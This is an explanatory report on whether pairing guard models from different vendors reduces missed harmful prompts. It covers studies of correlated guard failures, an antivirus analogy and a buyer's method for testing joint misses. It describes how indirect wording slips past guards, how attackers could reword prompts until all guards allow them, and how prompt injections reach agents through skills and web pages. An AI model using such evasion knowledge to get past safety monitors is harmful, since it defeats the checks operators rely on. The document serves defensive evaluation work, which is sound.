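Here "observed" is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if two equally accurate models made their mistakes independently. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of inputs by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

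Neither study shows how often two guards miss the same prompt. Kim and colleagues' measure can't be applied to guards, because two guards that both miss a harmful prompt have always given the same wrong answer, "allow". Goel and colleagues' measure would work on guards' verdicts, but they calculated it only for exam questions, and getting a chemistry question wrong is a different kind of failure from not recognising a disguised request for a weapon. Developers also train guards further, which could make their mistakes more or less alike. The studies are still a good reason not to assume that different companies' guards make different mistakes.

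### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards themselves. They put seven of them around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that is easy to attack, and then repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. Only one of the seven was a guard model. The others were:

- two checks for unusual-looking text
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity
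- an added instruction that encouraged the main model to refuse
- a wrapper that gave the model several slightly altered copies of each prompt and returned a response from the majority

The researchers used attack prompts for 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They point out that asking whether safeguards "fail together" can mean three different things:

1. Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each one?
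2. Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
3. What gets through when all the safeguards run together?

Each safeguard was attacked separately, and the results recorded which of the 100 requests got a harmful answer. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, these results had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Those correlations could come from differences between the requests rather than from weaknesses the safeguards share. If 70 requests nearly always get a harmful answer and 30 almost never do, even two completely useless safeguards will have correlated results.

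Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the unprotected model three times and used the average correlation between two runs, 0.62, as a baseline. No pair clearly exceeded it. Five of the 15 pairs were above it, but by 0.026 at most, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 depending on which two runs were compared. An automated grader had decided which answers were harmful, and it often disagreed with a human on the hardest cases. With the human's labels for those cases, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the baseline.

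The study also adjusted for difficulty, measured as how often a request succeeded against the unprotected model. This cut the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. On Llama-2 it accounted for only 34%. The attacks succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests there, too few for a stable baseline.

These results don't tie the shared failures to any particular combination of safeguards, but they also don't show that the safeguards failed independently. The cause matters to researchers, but a harmful request that gets past two safeguards does the same damage whether they share a flaw or the request is hard to stop.

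The second question matters most for a stack, since all its detectors see the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. One of the text checks and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Two others blocked only 7 and 30, while the guard model blocked 786. A buyer should therefore check that two products both block some attacks before interpreting the correlation between them.

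For the third question, the researchers attacked all seven safeguards together. The guard model stopped nearly every attack by itself, so they also tested the other six without it. Based on how each safeguard performed alone, 47% of attacks should have got past all six, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered that by 8 percentage points instead of the expected 18.

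The stack also refused far more harmless prompts than its safeguards did individually. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, because some safeguards changed what the main model or the other safeguards received. Guard models that only return a verdict on the original text can't interact this way, so the result is a reason for caution about stacks that rewrite prompts, but it doesn't predict how many harmless prompts two verdict-only guards would refuse.

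The guard model's performance depended heavily on the kind of attack. It let 3% of attempts succeed with one kind and 19% with another, although the second involved far fewer tries per request. The study compared different types of safeguard and included only one guard model, so it doesn't show whether another vendor's guard would have stopped the attacks that got past this one.

### Four guard models on the same requests

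*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares four guard models (Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard) and three detectors that read the main model's internal activity.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, stating the same aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. The main model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, was given each version eight times. It answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once, compared with 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

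The tests of pairs use the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. An operator most needs a guard for these requests, because the model doesn't refuse the softer version. Two automated graders agreed that the model had given a harmful answer to 297 of them, so a few of those counted as misses may have been harmless.

To compare the guards fairly, Karne set each one to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. At that setting, Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of the 344 requests, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. The table shows the results for pairs of guards when either one could block a request. The last column is the product of the two guards' miss rates.

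| Pair | The better guard alone missed | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 108 | 79 |
| Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 121 | 109 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 144 | 143 |
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 177 | 166 | 126 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 177 | 175 | 165 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 245 | 240 | 229 |

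The overlap in missed requests was greatest between WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which come from different organisations in different countries. Qwen3Guard caught 29% of the 344 requests, but only 6% of those that WildGuard missed. Adding Qwen3Guard to WildGuard would catch 11 more requests.

Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard failed almost independently. Adding Llama Guard 3 still prevented only nine misses, because it caught few of these requests. A second guard has to be good at catching the relevant attacks and also miss different ones from the first.

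WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard made the best pair and cut the misses from 153 to 108, but they also flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. When Karne adjusted gpt-oss-safeguard alone to flag 1.8% as well, its misses fell to 116. Accepting more false alarms from one guard therefore gave most of the pair's advantage without running a second.

Karne also tested pairs with false alarms capped, so that the two guards together could flag no more than 1% of ordinary prompts. Each guard therefore had to flag prompts less readily. The best pair then missed 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone, and all seven detectors together missed 184. When Karne averaged two detectors' scores instead of letting either one block, only one of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single detector. That pair was again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

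Between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next at this setting. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs, but a difference of eight or ten requests between two arrangements could still easily be noise. The results also depend on which ordinary user prompts are used to set the thresholds. When Karne used a different collection, every guard missed more requests, and WildGuard missed fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard (258 to 270). Operators who run the guards at their makers' default settings could also get different results.

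The study also tested the guards only on requests. A guard that checks the main model's answers may have an easier job, because harmful content may be much more obvious in an answer than in an indirect request. The study doesn't show how many of these cases such a guard would catch, or how often two such guards would miss the same answer.

### Why the overlap is larger on mixed traffic

With one or two exceptions, pairs of guards did not miss the same requests much more often than they would have if their misses were independent. This result could make a buyer too confident, because Karne had selected requests that were all hard in the same way. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts more overlap in misses on a mix of easy and hard requests.

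All four guards found indirect requests harder than blunt ones:

| Guard | Flagged of all 647 indirect requests | Flagged of all 647 blunt requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% |

If half the harmful prompts an operator receives are indirect and half are blunt, Qwen3Guard would miss 30.5% of them and WildGuard 23.5%. Multiplying these rates gives 7.2% as the share that gets past both, which is too low because nearly all the misses are indirect requests. Qwen3Guard misses 60% of those and WildGuard 46%, so even if the two failed independently on indirect requests, both would miss 27.6% of them, or 13.8% of all harmful prompts. The true figure would probably be higher, since the two guards also tend to miss the same indirect requests.

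Karne found good evidence that the wording itself causes the problem. In one experiment, Karne kept the text of indirect requests the same but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity by the average difference between indirect and blunt requests. Among the requests the main model answered, the share Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. The guard evidently relies on blunt language as a sign of harm.

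The main model also tends to fail on the same requests as the guards. Among indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those that the main model, Gemma, refused but only 4% of those that Gemma answered. WildGuard caught 63% and 47%, respectively. A standard list of harmful prompts includes many that the main model would have refused anyway, so a guard's score on that list overstates the protection it adds.

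Training one guard further may fix this shared weakness more easily than adding a second guard. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful and harmless requests, each written in all three styles. It then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the main model answered, up from 24%, when tested on requests it hadn't seen in training and with the threshold still set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. In the tests of pairs, no second guard added nearly as much. However, operators can only do this with published models, and Karne found that some sets of training examples made the guard worse on other tests.

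### A different vendor or a different method

Yang tested four general-purpose chat models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models) and 174 fixed rules as judges of AI agents' actions. The results also show how much changing the vendor helps compared with changing the method. The table shows how many of the 560 dangerous actions both members of each pair failed to stop. It counts a request for human review as a miss, and the last column again multiplies the two miss rates.

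| Pair | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 35 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 52 | 15 |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 53 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | 27 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | 32 | 11 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 14 | 11 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 7 | 8 |
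| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 14 | 15 |

Any two chat models missed the same action three to five times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and the overlap was about as large for models from different companies as for models from the same one. The rules and a chat model failed together about as often as expected by chance. Yang later tested a model from a third company, DeepSeek, on 431 of the actions. Its errors correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four models, about as strongly as theirs did with each other.

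A second company's model could still be useful. Of the 61 actions that Claude Opus missed, GPT-5.5 stopped 34, Claude Haiku stopped 26, and Claude Sonnet stopped 8. Part of the difference may be due to how Yang collected the data. Nobody recorded which version of GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts or when, and an older version of Opus answered nearly half of the batches meant for the newest one.

The rules' advantage depends on the actions being checked. The rules came from the same project as the test actions, and some were added because an earlier version missed actions that are now in the test. They missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from an area they weren't written for, mostly cloud computing. Yang also tested the detectors on a collection of risky code from another research team. Most missed more than half the snippets, and the overlap between the rules and the chat models was about halfway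 between none and complete. No attacker tried to get around the rules in any of these tests, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why changing vendors might do so little. Models can share training text, a base model, training procedures and the tools around them. Buying from another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model, but both vendors probably trained on much of the same public text. A fixed rule doesn't learn from that text. This argument is theoretical, with no measurements of its own, but it fits Yang's results well.

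A dedicated guard is in between, because it is a language model like Yang's judges but is specially trained for one task. Yang tested no such model. In Karne's tests, the guards' failures overlapped less than those of Yang's chat models. But the figures aren't comparable, because Karne's include only requests that were already hard, while Yang's cover both easy and hard actions.

### What is missing for commercial services

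All four of Karne's guards are published models. There seem to be no comparable figures on joint misses for the hosted services that many businesses buy, such as Azure AI Content Safety or Bedrock Guardrails.

*RealHarm* (2025) describes a test of ten moderation systems, including commercial services, on conversations in which real AI applications had gone wrong. The test measured how many harmful conversations each system caught and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged. These scores can't show how many misses two systems share. Counting shared misses requires each system's verdict on each conversation, which anyone who runs such a test already has.

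*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard on the same sentences using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge scored 0.60, while Llama Guard differed noticeably from both. The paper links this difference to the guards' definitions of harm, since Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and put more weight on privacy and intellectual property. The disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that Llama Guard would catch what the other two miss.

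## What the antivirus record implies for buying guard models from several providers

Without joint miss rates for hosted guards, a buyer may rely on the antivirus precedent instead. That argument assumes that engines from different vendors miss different malware, and that guard models resemble engines in the respects that make this so. Many people assume that guards from different vendors will cover one another's misses without making this argument. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that security writers routinely recommend stacking AI safeguards, in one case because their mistakes are "likely" to be uncorrelated, but have not measured whether the mistakes of any pair are correlated.

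### Do engines miss different malware?

The first premise is true only to a degree. Adding a second engine cut misses about tenfold in the 2008 honeypot data, but 31 of 35 engines missed the same file on the same day in 2012. The benefit also varied so much between pairs that even an antivirus buyer couldn't tell from the premise whether two particular products would work well together.

The second premise is harder to defend. Antivirus engines differ partly because their vendors receive different files, write their own signatures and choose which malware to deal with first. Guard models differ from antivirus engines in three ways that affect how often they fail on the same inputs.

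### Harm that a sandbox can show and harm that a policy defines

An analyst who doubts an antivirus verdict can run the program in a sandbox. If the program encrypts every document and demands money, the vendors that called it harmless were wrong and will normally correct their engines. A similar test often can't settle a disagreement between guard models about text, because what counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy.

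Different vendor policies can make joint misses either more or less common, depending on what the buyer wants to block. Guards with different policies flag different prompts, which can reduce joint misses, but some of the extra flags will be false alarms under the buyer's own policy. The buyer may also forbid something that no vendor's policy covers. If a bank doesn't want its chatbot to recommend shares, for example, every general-purpose guard may let such requests through.

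The best reply is that antivirus verdicts depend on policy too. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) draws the comparison with "potentially unwanted applications", which Microsoft classifies separately from malware. Testers can also run some text attacks. They can put a prompt injection on a web page, let an agent read the page in a sandbox, and see whether the agent obeys. This reply works well for prompt injections and many jailbreaks, but not for hate speech or medical advice, where the buyer has to decide what counts as harmful.

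### Signatures and training data

An antivirus engine's signatures often depend on which files its vendor happened to receive, so two vendors with different customers will have different gaps. A guard model generalises from its training examples instead of storing a separate entry for each attack, so it tends to miss whole styles of request, such as the indirect wording that all four of Karne's guards had difficulty with. Guards trained on similar text may well miss the same styles.

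One good reply is that antivirus engines also generalise, through heuristics and machine learning, and can share broad weaknesses too. Most of them, for example, failed to recognise ransomware disguised with Themida. Another is that guard vendors don't all train on the same data. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Lakera Guard*, a commercial guard, Lakera collected more than 80 million adversarial prompts from over a million players of Gandalf, its public challenge to trick an AI model. Competitors without those prompts might miss attacks that Lakera's guard catches.

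Vendors' private data can lead their guard models to miss different requests, but doesn't guarantee it. The few direct measurements are not encouraging. In Karne's test, Qwen3Guard caught only 6% of the requests that WildGuard missed, although different organisations built the two models. Of the three differences, this one weakens the argument from precedent the most.

### Shared files and private prompts

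VirusTotal shares flagged files with the vendors that missed them, so if a file gets past both of a buyer's engines but a third vendor catches it, both of the buyer's vendors may still receive it.

Prompts seem to have no equivalent. They can contain medical details, passwords or trade secrets, so businesses have good reason to keep them private. The security company F5 tells customers that text they submit for scanning "does not leave our Platform". VirusTotal (2026) describes a community plugin that connects AI agents to VirusTotal and, by default, looks up only the hashes of an agent's instruction files, to avoid uploading private prompts.

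Vendors that don't see each other's discoveries should remain more different, which makes a second guard more useful. But if an attack gets past both guards, neither vendor may hear about it, so both can keep missing it for much longer. Privacy therefore probably leaves more attacks that both guards miss, even if it also leaves more for a second guard to catch.

Researchers publish jailbreaks and whole training sets that guard developers use, but these public collections are a poor substitute for a feed of recent attacks on real customers. They contain only the attacks that researchers know about, and guards trained on the same collection will improve against the same kinds of attack.

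Nobody has measured how these effects add up. A buyer can reasonably expect a second vendor's guard to catch something the first one misses, but the antivirus record can't be used to predict how much. Finding out requires testing the two guards together.

### Is there a VirusTotal for prompts?

As of October 2026, no public service seems to run one prompt through many vendors' guards and show all their verdicts. LLMSecure's developer describes the tool on Product Hunt's *llmsecure* as "like VirusTotal for prompt injection", but it checks each submitted prompt, web address or file with two engines of its own, not with competing vendors' guards. One engine looks for known patterns, and the other monitors what a language model tries to do with the input.

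Buyers can make the comparison themselves. LiteLLM, gateway software that passes requests between applications and AI models, supports about 50 guardrail options, including Azure Content Safety, Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor. Mozilla.ai's *Guardrails* lists 40 guards and judges that developers can call through one software library. Some of these tools do something other than detect harmful content, such as hiding personal data or checking whether an answer is relevant.

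These tools are more like an organisation's own multi-engine gateway than like VirusTotal. The buyer has to run or pay for each guard, and the verdicts stay with the buyer. This makes private testing fairly easy but produces no public record of which guards fail together.

A public service would need users willing to upload their prompts. It would also help attackers, who could reword a prompt until every guard allowed it, as malware authors do with files on VirusTotal. Attackers can already do this with published guard models on their own computers, but a public service would let them test their prompts against the hosted ones at the same time.

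### Scanning AI files and add-ons

VirusTotal works with AI companies, but mainly to find malicious files. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models and datasets. These are ordinary malware scans, which can warn a developer that a model file may run malicious code when opened but can't show whether the model will answer a request for help making a weapon.

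VirusTotal also scans skills, add-ons that tell an AI agent how to do a task. A skill consists mostly of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The AI agent project OpenClaw began using VirusTotal to scan skills on its marketplace, ClawHub, in February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill into one file, computes its hash and checks VirusTotal for an existing report. If there isn't one, it uploads the file. It then blocks skills that VirusTotal finds malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and rescans everything daily.

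VirusTotal's Code Insight goes beyond ordinary malware scanning by using Google's Gemini model to read the skill, including any instructions that might push the agent into unsafe behaviour. But it relies on one model, checks the skill before anyone installs it, and doesn't check the prompts that the agent later receives. OpenClaw warns that malicious instructions in ordinary language won't trigger a virus signature.

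Checking whether a security tool is malicious is easy to confuse with testing how well it catches attacks. In May 2026, VirusTotal audited a skill called Prompt Guard, which has over 650 patterns for detecting prompt injections and other attacks. ClawHub's *Prompt Guard* shows that the skill passed, which means the audit did not find it malicious. The result doesn't show how many attacks the skill would catch.

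Studies of skills have also compared scanners, though they may not provide the missing evidence on guard models. Koc and colleagues ran three scanners on 67,453 skills: VirusTotal, a set of rules for suspicious code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to look for risks such as excessive permissions. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one and 468 were flagged by all three.

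The scanners disagreed largely because they were looking for different things:

| ClawHub's final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 206 | 73% | 7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 13% | 75% |

This is a good argument for using different kinds of check, but weak evidence that two products built for the same job will miss different attacks. The final verdicts also came from a language model rather than human reviewers, so the study can't measure true misses.

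The false alarms may be a more useful warning for buyers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of five scanners flagged 31% of 27,111 skills from another marketplace. The researchers then sampled skills that two of the scanners had both rated as serious, and compared 2,887 of them with the software projects they came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

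Requiring two flags would not have prevented these apparent false alarms, since two scanners had flagged every one. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model for the comparison and gave it only part of each project, so it could have cleared some malicious skills. However, two researchers independently reviewed 18 of the projects and judged all 18 harmless.

### Choosing a second guard by its joint misses

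Suppose a buyer already uses guard A and is considering B or C as a second guard. All three check the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and A misses 100.

| Second guard | Misses on its own | A's misses that it also misses | A's misses that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 150 | 30 | 70 |

On its own, B is much better than C, but under the one-out-of-n rule A and B together miss 70 prompts, while A and C miss 30. C adds more protection because it catches more of what A misses. The buyer should also try B with C. Based on the table, that pair could miss anywhere from 0 to 40 prompts, so replacing A could be the best choice.

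If the guards failed independently, A and B would both miss 8 prompts, and A and C would both miss 15. Ghanem suggests dividing the observed joint failures by the number expected if failures were independent, which gives 8.75 for A with B and 2 for A with C. This ratio helps in studying dependence but can be a bad way to choose a guard. A nearly useless guard that missed 900 prompts, including 90 of the 100 that A missed, would have a ratio of 1, the value for independent failures, but would catch only ten of A's misses.

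With 1,000 prompts, the difference between B and C is clear. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate is about 5.6% to 8.8% for A with B and 2.1% to 4.3% for A with C. Because both pairs checked the same prompts, the buyer can also calculate an interval for the difference between their joint miss rates, which is four percentage points, plus or minus at most two.

A test a tenth of the size would be much less convincing. A might miss ten of 100 prompts, with B also missing seven of those ten and C missing the other three. Even if B and C were equally good at catching A's misses, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

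The precision of the comparison depends mostly on how many prompts A misses. If A misses only 1%, the buyer needs about 10,000 harmful prompts to find 100 misses. The buyer can then count joint misses by running B and C on only those 100, which makes the test cheaper. If two guards have no joint misses on 1,000 prompts, their true joint miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

These calculations assume that each prompt is a separate test. In the 2008 antivirus data, 1,054 files came from 81 malware families, and attack prompts can be related in the same way. A thousand prompts built from 50 jailbreak templates may provide little more information than 50 unrelated prompts.

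The buyer also needs to count false alarms. Suppose the guards check 10,000 harmless prompts from the buyer's own traffic. Guard A flags 100 of them. Guard B flags 90, including 60 that A also flags, and guard C flags 300, including 40 that A also flags.

| | A alone | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts missed, of 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 10,000 | 100 | 130 | 360 |

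If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, choosing C instead of B stops 40 more harmful prompts per million but blocks about 23,000 more harmless ones. Choosing C is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 574 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss might be that bad for an agent that can transfer money, but probably not for a recipe chatbot.

### What to ask vendors and how to test

In AV-Comparatives' list, 25 antivirus brands used 15 engines, so buyers of guards should count the underlying technologies as well as the brands. One entry in *Guardrails* is a hosted service that runs IBM's Granite Guardian, so it would add little for someone already running that model. LiteLLM lists CrowdStrike AIDR and Pangea as separate options but says both use "configurable detection policies". The shared description is a good reason to ask whether they use the same detector, though it isn't evidence that they do.

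Buyers should also ask who or what labelled the training data, since guards can learn a labelling model's mistakes, much as other engines repeated Kaspersky's Bredolab error. If two vendors used labels from the same model, the buyer can add the kinds of prompts that model tends to misjudge to the test. A guard trained on a vendor's own labels may still make the same mistakes as other guards, so buyers should run the test whatever the vendors answer.

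The test prompts should be recent. Old jailbreaks can make guards look better than they are, because developers may have trained on them. Similarly, antivirus vendors had days to react to the malware in Haq and colleagues' study before the first scan. The benchmark table on Mozilla.ai's page for Meta's *Prompt Guard* has a "Contam." column, apparently to show whether a guard was trained on the test prompts. If both guards have already seen the prompts, the buyer will undercount the attacks that both miss. Attacks from the buyer's recent traffic are better, as are prompts that testers write themselves.

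One test isn't enough, since 40 of 46 antivirus engines stopped detecting some malware they used to catch. Results can also change for reasons nobody can identify afterwards. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer and colleagues examined in early 2026, but only 8% of those in Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May. The marketplace had grown enormously in between, and the studies may have counted warnings differently, so the figures don't show whether the scanner changed.

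A buyer can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed set of prompts and rerunning it whenever a guard changes, and at regular intervals for hosted services that may change without notice. A second set with new attacks will show whether the guards can detect them.

Buyers should choose a voting rule based on the false alarms it produces on their own traffic. A setting that works for one kind of traffic may fail on another, as Zhu and colleagues found with obfuscated programs. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of one collection of harmless instructions and found that this rate did not hold on other harmless collections.

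If the buyer in the example blocked a prompt only when both guards, A and C, flagged it, false alarms would fall from 360 to 40. But the pair would miss 220 harmful prompts, more than twice as many as A alone. As a compromise, the buyer could block prompts that both guards flag and send those that only one flags to a person, provided there are few enough to read.

### When to buy something other than a second guard

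Replacing the first guard with a better one may help more than adding a second. In Haq and colleagues' large malware collection, the median engine detected 72% of samples from the 20 most common families, but nine of the 87 engines averaged over 95%. Two engines that each caught 72% would together miss about 8% even if their misses were independent. Someone with a median engine would therefore do better to switch to one of those nine than to add another median engine. The study included no harmless files, though, so some of the nine may also have raised many false alarms.

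A single guard and a pair can be compared fairly only at the same false alarm rate. If the buyer can adjust A to block 3.6% of harmless prompts, the same share as A and C together, and A then misses fewer than 30 harmful ones, the buyer has no reason to pay for C. Karne's tests suggest that this can happen. With false alarms limited to 1%, no pair in which either guard could block a prompt beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. When every available guard misses the same kind of request, a buyer who runs a published model will often gain more from training it further than from adding another guard.

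Restricting what a model can do is likely to be the best safeguard when the harm requires an action. LiteLLM, for example, lets an operator list the tools a model may or may not use. If an agent that summarises email has no permission to send messages, a prompt injection can't make it email a customer's data to an attacker, however well the attacker words it. The operator can set this limit without having seen the attack. Yang's results for fixed rules also support this approach, at least for the kinds of action the rules were written to cover.

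Koc and colleagues recommend running skills in a sandbox and recording what they do, which they consider the most accurate check, though it takes a lot of resources. Sandboxing and permissions don't help much when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a poison. Permissions can't stop a chatbot from writing those instructions, so the operator still needs a guard model that recognises the harmful request or answer.

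A second guard is the better purchase when the buyer can't retrain or adjust the first, no single product does as well as the pair, and the pair catches many more attacks than the first alone at a false alarm rate the buyer can accept. A second guard can also provide some protection if an update makes the first worse, as long as the two don't run on the same model.
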